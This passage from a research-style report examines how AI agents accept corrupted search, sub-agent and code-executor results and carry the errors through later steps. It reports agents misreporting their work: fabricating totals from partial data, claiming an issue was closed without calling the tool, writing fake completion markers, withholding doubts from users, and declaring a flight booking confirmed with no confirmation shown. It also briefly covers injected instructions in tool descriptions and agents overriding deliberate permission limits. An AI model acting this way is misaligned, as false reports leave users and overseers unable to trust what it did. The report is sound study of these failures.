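| Web search | Answer to another question ("11" as chancellor) | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
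| Sub-agent | False claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Plausible error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Less plausible results misled the agents less often. When the false result was the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" for the chancellor, agents accepted it in about one run in eight. They accepted invented names and absurd numbers about three times as often, probably because an invented person is at least the right kind of answer to a question about a person.

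The rates for different tools are not directly comparable. An agent that summarises a summary may leave out the false claim, which counts as not adopting it. When six of the models received correct summaries, the true claim appeared in only 68.1% of their answers, so an adoption rate of about 40% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. The search rates count only runs in which the false answer reached the agent, whereas the arithmetic rates also include runs in which the agent never got a result from the executor. The arithmetic rates therefore slightly understate how often agents accept a false number they have read.

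The averages also combine models with very different adoption rates. For plausible search results, adoption ranged from 41.1% for Gemini-3.7-flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. For arithmetic, it ranged from 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.4%, again for GPT-5.4-nano. Muse's low rate in arithmetic did not carry over to search, where it adopted 67.7% of the plausible results.

*The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread with mostly older models and a different set of 1,500 queries. Its browsing agents accepted between 28.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 67.7% (Llama 3.1-70B) of the false information they retrieved. The three-page abstract does not explain how the false content got into the results, so the agreement with Yang and colleagues is only rough.

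### When believing the tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate doesn't by itself show a fault. People give agents a search tool because a model's memory is incomplete and out of date, and the tool would be useless if it could never change the agent's answer. The six models in Yang and colleagues' follow-up tests answered about 53% of the search questions correctly from memory and 94.2% with genuine search results. An agent that always accepted its search results would therefore answer more questions correctly than one that never searched, unless false results affected more than about 44% of the questions.

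The override rate covers only questions the model could answer correctly on its own. A plausible false search result replaced the correct answer on 56.4% of these questions, and in those cases the user would have been better off with an agent that had no search tool.

It can be reasonable for a model to accept a false result over its own correct answer, because the model, unlike the researchers, doesn't know that its answer is correct. A model that is right about half the time should usually accept the result when a normally reliable search contradicts it. This is easiest to defend for facts that change. For example, a model asked who is chancellor can sensibly assume that there has been an election since its training ended.

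On average, models were about as easy to sway on facts that never change as on facts that do, although by the same reasoning they should be much harder to sway on fixed facts. The override rate was 53.9% for fixed facts, 53.6% for slowly changing ones and 56.1% for fast-changing ones. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never went into orbit, after reading the corrupted results.

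The average combines model families that behaved differently, however. The two Gemini models behaved roughly as the defence predicts. Gemini-3.7-flash, for example, gave up 17.4% of its correct answers on fixed facts and 34.4% on fast-changing ones. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, giving up 80.6% on fixed facts and 50.0% on fast-changing ones. So the possibility that the world has changed may explain some of Gemini's overrides, but not GPT-OSS-20B's.

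Accepting a false result is easier to excuse in the search test, because a second search could not expose the error and would have seemed to confirm it. According to the paper's appendix, the editing model rewrote the results of every search, including searches with new wording. Each set of results had to contain the false answer and no detectable trace of the true one, even in web addresses. If no page addressed the question, the editing model added the false answer to the most relevant one.

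These search rates apply when all the evidence an agent can find is false and only its memory contradicts it, as would happen behind a dishonest router that altered every result. An agent that found one false page among five would have more reason for doubt and would probably accept the false result less often. A second call to the sub-agent did not help, since it returned the same text.

### Errors that a quick check would catch

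Accepting a false result is harder to excuse in arithmetic, because the answers never change and the models solved 85.3% of the problems without a tool. Running the same program again would not have helped, because the harness applied the same factor each time, but an agent could have detected the tampering by asking the executor to compute 2 + 2. It could also have worked out the answer itself and had the program print whether the two results matched, since the harness altered numbers but not words.

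Models that could solve a problem alone could still accept a false answer to it. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse each solved about 93% of the problems alone. When the executor's output contained plausible errors, GPT-5.4-nano abandoned its correct answer 60.2% of the time and Muse 4.7% of the time.

The models were far less likely to adopt a false result with the wrong sign than one with the right sign but the wrong size. On problems they could solve alone, they adopted 50.9% of the plausible errors that kept the sign and 15.5% of those that reversed it. The difference is clearest for powers, because a positive number raised to any power is positive, so a negative result is obviously wrong. Gemma-4-31B never adopted a result with a reversed sign, but it adopted 48% of the false powers. Only about half of the false powers had kept their sign, so it must have adopted nearly all of those. It seems to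 have checked only whether the result was plausible, without recalculating it.

Some models missed even obvious errors. GPT-OSS-120B adopted the false output in every run with a logarithm. The correct answers were all positive, but in half of the logarithm problems the false output had a reversed sign, which made it negative. The logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, for example, is about 7.05, and it can't be negative because both numbers are greater than 1.

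The models adopted false results least often for addition (13.0%) and remainders (15.8%) and most often for logarithms (57.1%). Sign changes don't fully explain this pattern, because among results that kept their sign, the models still adopted 20.5% of false sums and 64.4% of false products. Models can add two numbers more easily than they can multiply them, so they probably predict sums more confidently.

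### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models usually adopted fewer false results than smaller models of the same family. The difference was largest for summaries, where Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5% of the plausible false claims and Gemma-4-12B adopted 61.4%. For the novels alone, the rates were 0.7% and 64.3%, presumably because the larger model retained more about the books from training. But on arithmetic, GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more false results than GPT-OSS-20B (58.0% versus 54.6%).

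Longer reasoning also lowered adoption in the two Qwen models, with the largest drops in search and arithmetic. In the larger model, adoption of plausible false results fell from 75.7% to 57.7% in search and from 37.9% to 19.2% in arithmetic. The gains were less consistent elsewhere, and in the summary test the override rate rose slightly in both thinking versions.

Four more capable models did somewhat better than the average, but not well. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, running each question once with the tool and once without. The models' adoption rates for plausible false answers ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%.

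These figures are less certain than the main results. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, and a single correct answer without the tool may be a lucky guess. The rates also exclude runs where the false answer never reached the agent. Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate of the four but received the false answer in 60.0% of its runs, while Grok 4.6 received it in all of its runs. Over all 90 questions, Sonnet 5 therefore gave the false answer about 36% of the time and Grok 4.6 about 49%.

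One study appears to show the opposite effect of size. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked small Qwen2.5 models to sort research papers by topic. Their tool was a separate classifier that used the citations between papers. It was often wrong, but nobody had tampered with it. The agents' agreement with the classifier rose with model size, from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion. The paper concludes that stronger models defer more.

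Deferring was mostly a good choice here. Across three groups of papers, the largest agent was right 29% to 71% of the time with the classifier and only 16% to 42% without any tool. Wang and Vemuri object that looking up the topics of neighbouring papers would have done better in one group, 81% against 71%, but they gave that lookup to a different agent. Their stronger evidence is that in 83% of queries the largest agent made a single call, read the suggested topic and never asked for a score the classifier could return, which was meant to flag its likely errors. The models were smaller than any model of known size in Yang and colleagues' test. At that scale, some of the rise in agreement may only reflect a growing ability to use a tool at all.

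### The same number from a user

Yang and colleagues tested whether agents trust false content because it comes from a tool. They gave six models the same kind of plausible false content outside tool results, either in the user's question or in the prompt under a heading that marked it as context.

| Content | Tool result | Supplied by the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
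| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Adoption barely changed for summaries and rose somewhat for search results under a context heading. The difference was much larger for code output, where models adopted a false number in 40.2% of runs when it came from the executor and in 1.8% when a user stated it. On problems the models could solve alone, the rates were 39.4% and 0.2%.

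When the user supplied the correct number, the models were right about 97% of the time, compared with 86% when they had no number and no tool, so they did not simply ignore the user's number. They apparently used correct numbers and rejected wrong ones, which is how an agent should treat the output of its own program.

Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions differ in tool access and in the structure of the interaction as well as in presentation, so the gap between them doesn't establish that numbers from a tool carry special authority. With the executor, the system prompt told the model to use the tool to solve the problem, and the model read the output of a program it had written. A model with no tool has to check the number by doing the calculation itself, which gives it the right answer. The instruction to use the tool may account for much of the gap.

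Tool access also mattered in *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), which compared malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description with the same instructions in a chat message. GPT-OSS-120B followed them in 47.3% of cases through the tool and 12.2% through chat, but the chat version didn't offer the same tools. When it did, its rate rose to 36.7%, which removed most of the difference. Following an instruction is different from believing a false number, but the original comparison had the same flaw as the one in the earlier experiment.

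*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) shows that the apparent authority of a tool can disappear when the alternative is an equally prominent piece of text. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of a named item or abstain. It adopted a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the false code appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant instead, the model adopted it in none of 46 trials. These results nearly led Bronder to the wrong conclusion, that the tool result carried more authority. Bronder then told the model in advance that it would receive two records, one from a tool and one as plain text, and placed both in the last message. The model adopted the false code from plain text in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool in 57 of 60. It had no evidence against any of these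 codes, so the trials don't measure how gullible it is.

How trustworthy a source appears may matter more than whether it is a tool or a user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a user and another source each backed a different wrong answer. When models changed their answer, they tended to side with whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, even against the user. A code executor is normally more trustworthy than a user who states a logarithm to three decimal places. This could explain part of the gap for code output, though Yang and colleagues' test can't separate it from the effect of having a tool.

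### Longer tasks and two corrupted tools

Most work that people give to agents is harder than single questions and sums, so Yang and colleagues also tested each tool on a more demanding task. The override rate was 47.3% for search questions that require several linked facts and 21.4% for arithmetic word problems. Adoption on the word problems was 21.5%, well below the rate for bare sums, even though the false results always had the same sign as the correct ones.

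The highest rates came from multiple-choice questions about long documents. The agent could not see the document and relied on a sub-agent's reading report, in which the researchers had changed one decisive sentence. Agents adopted the false answer in 94.7% of runs, with an override rate of 91.9%. The override rate is less damning than it looks because some of the overridden answers were probably guesses. Each question had four options, so a model that guesses at random will get at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time. An agent with no access to the text had little reason to prefer a guess to a report.

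In the last test, the agent had to use two tools in sequence. For each problem, it had to look up a literary fact with search or a sub-agent, find the number for that fact in a table, and use the code executor to do a calculation with that number. Yang and colleagues corrupted the fact and the calculation with plausible errors. The false fact was always another entry in the table, so the agent could still find a number for it.

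Six models tried 54 such problems. They solved 98.4% using search and 98.8% using the sub-agent when the results were genuine. When both results were corrupted, accuracy fell to 19.8% with search and 26.2% with the sub-agent. Agents adopted the false fact in 62.6% of the search runs in which they received it, and the false calculation in 52.7%. If the two mistakes were independent, an agent would avoid both about 18% of the time, close to the 19.8% that Yang and colleagues observed. Most of an agent's answers can therefore be wrong even if it accepts each false result only about half the time.

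The estimate is rough because the problems used only nine different facts and some agents did not always receive both corrupted results. GPT-OSS-20B received both in only 11 of its 54 search runs. The researchers also didn't run a version with only one tool corrupted, so the results don't show how much of the drop in accuracy each corrupted tool caused.

The same kind of failure can happen without tampering. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model knew the correct value of an identifier, but its search sub-agent found an incorrect value online. A second sub-agent put the incorrect value into a program, which computed a wrong final answer.

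## How does a bad result affect the rest of a task?

An agent that accepts a false result usually builds further work on it. Suppose the agent with the revenue query reads 4,812,300 instead of 4,182,300 and has to write a short report on the quarter. If revenue in the previous quarter was 4,000,000, the agent calculates growth of 20.3% instead of 4.6%. It searches the company's records for the cause of the jump and settles on a large new contract, which most companies have whether or not their revenue jumped. Then it forecasts the next quarter from the higher figure.

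The agent has now used the false figure in a calculation and to choose what to search for. The figure also stays in the history, which the harness sends to the model again at every step. By the end, the history contains a growth rate, an explanation and a forecast that all agree with the figure because they derive from it. A model that rereads the history could easily treat them as independent support for the figure.

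### Worse than no evidence

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how bad results affected an agent over a whole task. The agent had up to eight steps to search a collection of Wikipedia pages, look up passages and give an answer. The prompt, the loop and the available actions stayed the same, and only the text the tools returned changed. That text contained faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence about the question.

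The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page. The agent therefore often needs one result to write its next query. In the misleading condition, the agent received paragraphs from other pages instead of the evidence it had requested. Most of these paragraphs were probably accurate but about the wrong subject.

HotpotQA answers receive an F1 score, which measures how many words they share with the correct answer. If *p* is the share of the agent's words that appear in the correct answer, and *r* is the share of the correct answer's words that the agent gave, then

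F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the agent writes "Curie", then *p* = 1, *r* = 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The table gives averages out of 100. It also includes FEVER, a test in which the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim.

| Task | Model | Faithful results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
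| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER (% correct) | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

In every row of the table, the agent with a bad tool did worse than the agent in the no-evidence column, which had to rely on its memory. Without that column, the table would only show the unsurprising result that bad results do harm.

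These scores also give a rough idea of how reliable a tool has to be to be better than no tool. If a share *q* of tasks gets misleading results throughout and the rest get faithful ones, Qwen2.5-7B's expected score is 44.8 − 40.1*q*, which is below its no-evidence score when *q* exceeds 56%. A model that knows more needs a more reliable tool. For GPT-4o the threshold is only about 21%, because it can answer many of the questions from memory and gains less from a good tool.

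The scores may overstate how far the agents accepted the misleading results. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when its results were misleading, so it probably ran out of steps in many runs before answering. An agent that receives no evidence has more reason to stop searching and answer from memory. The FEVER scores of 11.0% and 3.1% also suggest that many runs ended without an answer, since they are far worse than random guessing among a few labels. Running out of steps is a failure, but it differs from adopting a false answer, and a higher step limit might change the scores.

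This objection applies less to a smaller test with a calculator, because the calculator's results were false and not merely irrelevant. On 100 school mathematics problems, the harness shifted the calculator's whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated a calculation. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of the problems with a correct calculator, 52% without its results and 14% with the faulty one. These problems take several steps, so an agent that accepts one wrong intermediate value will usually get the final answer wrong.

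### When later evidence is good

In another version of the HotpotQA test, only Qwen2.5-7B's first search returned a misleading result, and every later result was faithful. The model scored 39.1 F1, compared with 44.8 when all results were faithful and 22.3 when it had no evidence. When every search returned related pages that lacked the supporting facts, it scored 9.5. Most of the harm therefore came from bad results that persisted, as they would with a dishonest router or a cache that kept returning the same outdated answer.

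Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the performance loss that Qwen2.5-7B showed under full corruption. One bad result hurt GPT-4o much less, but its performance collapsed when the bad results continued.

The finding for Qwen2.5-7B is hard to reconcile with its F1 of 39.1, since a misleading first search lowered its score by only 5.7 points there, while misleading results throughout lowered it by 40.1. The two tests may have used different kinds of misleading text. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the contrast between the models is less certain than the main comparison.

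Qwen2.5-7B failed more often in runs where it hedged more in its first step, so expressions of doubt were not a sign of recovery. It may have hedged because the evidence was poor, but it often continued to follow that evidence.

These models are old, and most are small. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and the others have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Newer agents probably recover more often, but even the four more capable models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned at least a third of their correct answers when given false search results.

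### Partial data and plain refusals

An agent's chance of recovering also depends on what the bad result looks like. Kaynar and colleagues tested this with 30 tasks on real files, databases and a local web server. The tasks needed at least two to seven tool calls, and each had an alternative route to the correct answer. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault:

- timeouts, network errors and locked databases, which cleared half the time when the agent tried again;
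- refused permissions, login demands, missing files and failed commands, which never cleared;
- malformed output and partial results, which stayed bad however often the agent repeated the call.

Four agents each completed 525 runs with a planned fault, for a total of 2,100. A language model compared every final answer with the known correct one. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

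| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 recovered about equally often, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabricated answers, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. A user of Haiku would therefore have had less warning that something had gone wrong.

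Partial results were the worst fault for every agent, with fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs. Even DeepSeek fabricated answers in 27.2% of its runs. When the system refused permission, only 15.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer and 78.1% in an honest failure. A refusal makes it obvious that the data is missing, so the agent can look for another route or report the gap. But a partial table can still look complete, and the agent can total it, average it and compare it with last year's figures without getting an error.

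This is how the agent in the earlier example reported revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. It correctly added the rows it received, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for its answer. But the total was about a third too low, and any budget or forecast that used it would also be too low.

The 38.3% probably understates the danger of partial data. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it left the tool's result unchanged, for example because the result had only one row.

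Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents go wrong by accepting bad data when they first see it, not because repeated failures make them less reliable. When a fault never cleared, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because agents mostly repeat calls after obvious refusals, which lead to honest failures anyway. The researchers' separate test is better evidence because it varied only the content of the failure. The variants included partial data, an explicit denial, and an empty but valid result. The empty result led to fabricated answers in 19.8% of runs, close to the rate for the denial.

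They also claim that the type of fault matters more than the model. The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Neither explains much, and testing four other agents might reverse their order.

Recovery rates also depend on what the agents are allowed to do. Only 6.6% of runs in which the agent was denied permission ended in a correct answer, partly because the testbed stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek's rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In real use, an agent that can change permissions might override a restriction that someone set on purpose.

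### An outline in place of the report

A replacement can change the rest of a task even if it contains nothing false and the agent knows about it. For example, the harness may save a long result to a file and give the agent an outline instead. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water and can produce reports of more than 800,000 characters.

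The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running simulations in PHREEQC. In one condition, the agent received the simulation report, shortened if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, it received a table of contents with line numbers and could open any part of the report. In both conditions, the agent could also have PHREEQC write chosen values to a second file with more digits.

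PHREEQC gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations the agents had requested. For the questions with numeric answers, they checked whether the agent had computed the correct value, whether it had seen it, and whether it had answered with it.

| Model | What the agent received | Computed the correct value | Saw it, if computed | Answered with it, if seen |
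|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Report | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Outline | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Report | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Outline | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Report | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Outline | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

With the outline, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about as often as before but answered with it less often. Across all questions, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, although the drop for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 had no detectable net loss, because it computed the correct value more often with the outline. The two Claude models in the study had no detectable net loss either.

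The GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs and mostly answered from the file they had defined themselves. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The options included 2.750 and 2.751, and GPT-5.1 cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, so it chose 2.750. When cutting off digits gave a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of 35. In other runs, the agent's own file contained a different quantity from the one in the question, so the agent never saw the value it needed.

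To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one twice, once with the report and once with the outline. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the outline (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Telling the agents to answer from the report brought the last column of the table back to about 99%, but telling them to round correctly did not. The loss therefore came mainly from the agents' choice of file.

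The harm is partly specific to these questions, because their options often differ only in the last digit. In most work, 2.75065 would do as well as 2.751. But if a log showed only the simulation and the final answer, a reader couldn't tell that the agent had ignored the tool's result.

### What stays in the history

A bad result can cause errors after the step that used it, because it stays in the history and influences how the model continues. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. In each turn, the model looked up the number for a word and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even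 if that total was wrong.

Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for the largest models, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not lose accuracy, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The planted errors were in the model's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a false tool result would affect accuracy.

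A model may be less likely to correct a false claim when it reads the claim as its own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, summarise an experiment by Chen and colleagues with wrong claims in mathematics and logic problems. The rate at which models explicitly corrected a claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when it came from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared as the model's own thought. If this carries over to agents, an agent is less likely to correct a false revenue figure once it has repeated the figure in its own reasoning.

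Compaction can make that problem worse, because the model can no longer reread the original result. The sample code in OpenAI's developer guide *Context Engineering* (2025) adds the summary to the history as an assistant message, so any false figure in it appears as the model's own statement. The guide warns that a bad fact in a summary can "poison" later behaviour, but also notes that a summary can correct or leave out earlier mistakes.

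Later compactions start from the earlier summary and, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, can only discard more information. The agent may still be able to repeat the original call, but it needs a reason to. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes the problem in an agent that played Pokémon. False information about the state of the game got into the agent's goals and summary and often took a very long time to undo. At least some of the agent's false beliefs may have come from the model's training, not from a tool.

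Correcting the history may not be enough if the agent has already changed files or records. In ChainSWE, a test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp also summarise, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they worked on code left by earlier fixes. By the same logic, an agent that entered a false revenue total in a spreadsheet could later read it back as a genuine tool result.

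### Fake completion markers

An agent can also copy wording from the task history. *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, a TechNewsWorld article by Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development platform Quarterback, describes a coding agent that copied its own completion records. In long sessions, the harness compressed finished steps into summaries, and the agent began to report actions it had not taken. When asked to close an issue, it would reply, "Done — issue #377 is now closed," although it had called no tool and the issue was still open.

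The developers suspected that the model could no longer distinguish actions it had taken from actions it had only described. They added a text marker to each summarised turn, listing the tools the agent had called. The model then began to write these markers itself, as ordinary text, without calling the tools. When the harness compressed these replies, the fake markers ended up in the history alongside the genuine ones, giving the model more examples to copy.

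Cavale reports that the agent was making false claims before the markers existed, although the article's title blames the safeguard. The markers made those claims more convincing, and perhaps more frequent.

The article doesn't identify the system or the model and contains no dates, logs or counts. No fuller account appears to be public. Cavale's main evidence is that the same model called its tools correctly in short sessions, but long sessions differ from short ones in many ways besides the markers.

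Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a better test for such claims. A researcher would restore the agent to a saved point in the middle of the task, remove only the markers from its history, and see whether it still faked completions. Restoring the agent accurately is hard. In their trial, tool calls failed at random, and runs restored from identical snapshots diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases at a 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at 20%. The snapshots had not saved the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed.

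Similar incidents make Cavale's explanation plausible. *fix: add anti-imitation instruction to recall tool description*, a code change on GitHub, responds to a model that imitated a memory tool's markers instead of calling the tool. JetBrains' *When Tool Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025) describes the opposite error. After about 100 messages of tool calls and results, a harness asked the model for the key facts so far, and the model wrote another tool call instead. The harness stored that tool call as the compressed history, and the agent restarted the task.

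In Cavale's case, the harness could have caught the false claim without judging the agent's text, because its record would have contained no call to close issue 377.

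## Does the user find out?

In Cavale's case, the harness had a record that contradicted the agent, but the user saw only the reply, as most users of agents do. A warning that a tool result is wrong or incomplete has to get from the software that changed the result into the model's reasoning, then into the final answer, and then onto the user's screen. If it gets lost on the way, only someone who reads the log can find it.

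### Where a warning can disappear

Suppose an agent has to add up a company's third-quarter orders, which total $4,182,300. A privacy filter removes the orders of customers who have asked the company to hide their data, leaving $3,650,000.

If the filter removes the rows without a notice, the model receives a table that looks complete, so it has no reason to warn the user. If the filter adds a note that it withheld 212 rows, the model may miss the note among thousands of rows or assume that the missing orders are small. The model may also conclude in its reasoning that the total is incomplete and still answer, "Third-quarter revenue was $3.65 million," because the user asked for a figure. If the model does add a caveat, the program that displays the answer may collapse it or copy only the figure into a dashboard. If the log stores only what the model read, an auditor who adds up its rows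 will also get $3,650,000 and conclude that the answer was right.

When the filter removes rows without notifying the agent, the agent's answer is sincere. It added every row it received, but the sum it gave the user was more than half a million dollars too low.

The figure alone doesn't show whether the agent used the tool's result. Soni points out in *ToolFailBench* that skipping a needed tool, ignoring its result and inventing content after the call can all look alike in a final accuracy score. Soni gave 19 models 750 tasks in which a mock tool result contradicted a plausible guess. With two models excluded for calling tools almost indiscriminately, the median model ignored the result in 12.24% of the finance tasks and 0.68% of the cybersecurity tasks. The finance tasks asked for values such as share prices, for which a model can easily guess a believable number.

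### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Agents that accept a false result rarely warn the user. When Yang and colleagues corrupted the results of search and code tools, warnings appeared in 4.2% of the final answers that contained the false content (1,085 of 25,659). Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of its search answers that contained false content. Without Muse, the overall rate was 1.5%. More than half of the remaining warnings came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which warned in about 10% of its answers. The other 12 models together warned in about 0.7% of theirs. These counts include both absurd and plausible false results.

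The 4.2% applies only to users who received the false answer, almost none of whom got a warning with it. It doesn't measure how often agents disclose a conflict in general. The search test put answers that gave both the true and the false value, without choosing between them, in a separate category, so the rate leaves out what may be the most useful kind of disclosure.

The agents had often noticed that something was wrong. They tended to make more tool calls when the results were false than when they were correct, and nearly every model did so with the code executor. Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that six models wrote just before a final answer that contained a plausible false result. The table leaves out the two Gemini models' code runs because only eight of those runs had readable reasoning.

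| Model | Tool | Runs with readable reasoning | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the correct value | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | Code | 355 of 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | Code | 173 of 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Code | 499 of 544 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Code | 368 of 439 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | Search | 731 of 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
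| Qwen3-235B-Think | Search | 670 of 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Search | 445 of 821 | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Search | 418 of 639 | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Search | 43 of 519 | 62.8% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | Search | 116 of 387 | 18.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

In 259 of its 355 code runs, the smaller Qwen model wrote the correct value in its reasoning and still gave the user the false one without a warning.

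Qwen's full reasoning is available, but OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and for many runs not even those. A low figure for a GPT model could mean that its reasoning contained few doubts about its tools or that the summary left them out. The table therefore doesn't show that Qwen models doubt their tools more than GPT models do.

The conflict figures are also somewhat too high, because the language model that labelled the reasoning counted remarks about rounding, formatting or a failed execution as conflicts, along with doubts about the value itself. On search runs by the two Qwen models, its labels matched the consensus of human annotators in 87.8% of cases, and most of the errors were conflicts that the humans did not see. The figures for the correct value are harder to dismiss, since the right number had to appear in the text, though the model that wrote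 it may not have believed it.

### Is leaving out a doubt dishonest?

The Qwen answers leave out something the user needed to know, as an accountant would by working out one total, reading a different one off a machine, and reporting the machine's total without mentioning the difference. It is fair to call this an omission whatever happened inside the model, because the user loses the information either way.

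It is harder to show that the model was deceiving anyone, because its written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models' stated reasoning diverged from the process behind their answers. A sentence that expresses doubt, or one that explains the doubt away, might therefore have had no influence on the final number.

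The model may also have raised a doubt about the tool's result and then wrongly dismissed it. For example, it might estimate 200, get 160 from the executor and conclude that the executor is more precise. Its answer would then be mistaken but sincere. Showing deception would require evidence that the model still believed the tool's number was false when it answered, and the published counts don't separate doubts the model had resolved from doubts it still held.

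The arithmetic test also gave the models little reason to comment. The prompt required them to use the executor and end with the answer on its own line, to three decimal places. None of the standard prompts called for warnings, though Yang and colleagues also tried one that did. The format still allowed warnings, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave them in 9.6% of its false arithmetic answers.

### Reports of things that no tool showed

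In these experiments, the false value came from a tool, but agents sometimes report events for which they have no tool result at all. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes ran three models on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks to see whether the models would expose sensitive data, and found other problems while reading the transcripts.

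In one run, the agent had to book flights on a travel website and add them to the user's calendar. After it clicked the Pay button, the browser tool returned a suggestion to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The tool had returned no such message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed," and told the user that the booking was complete.

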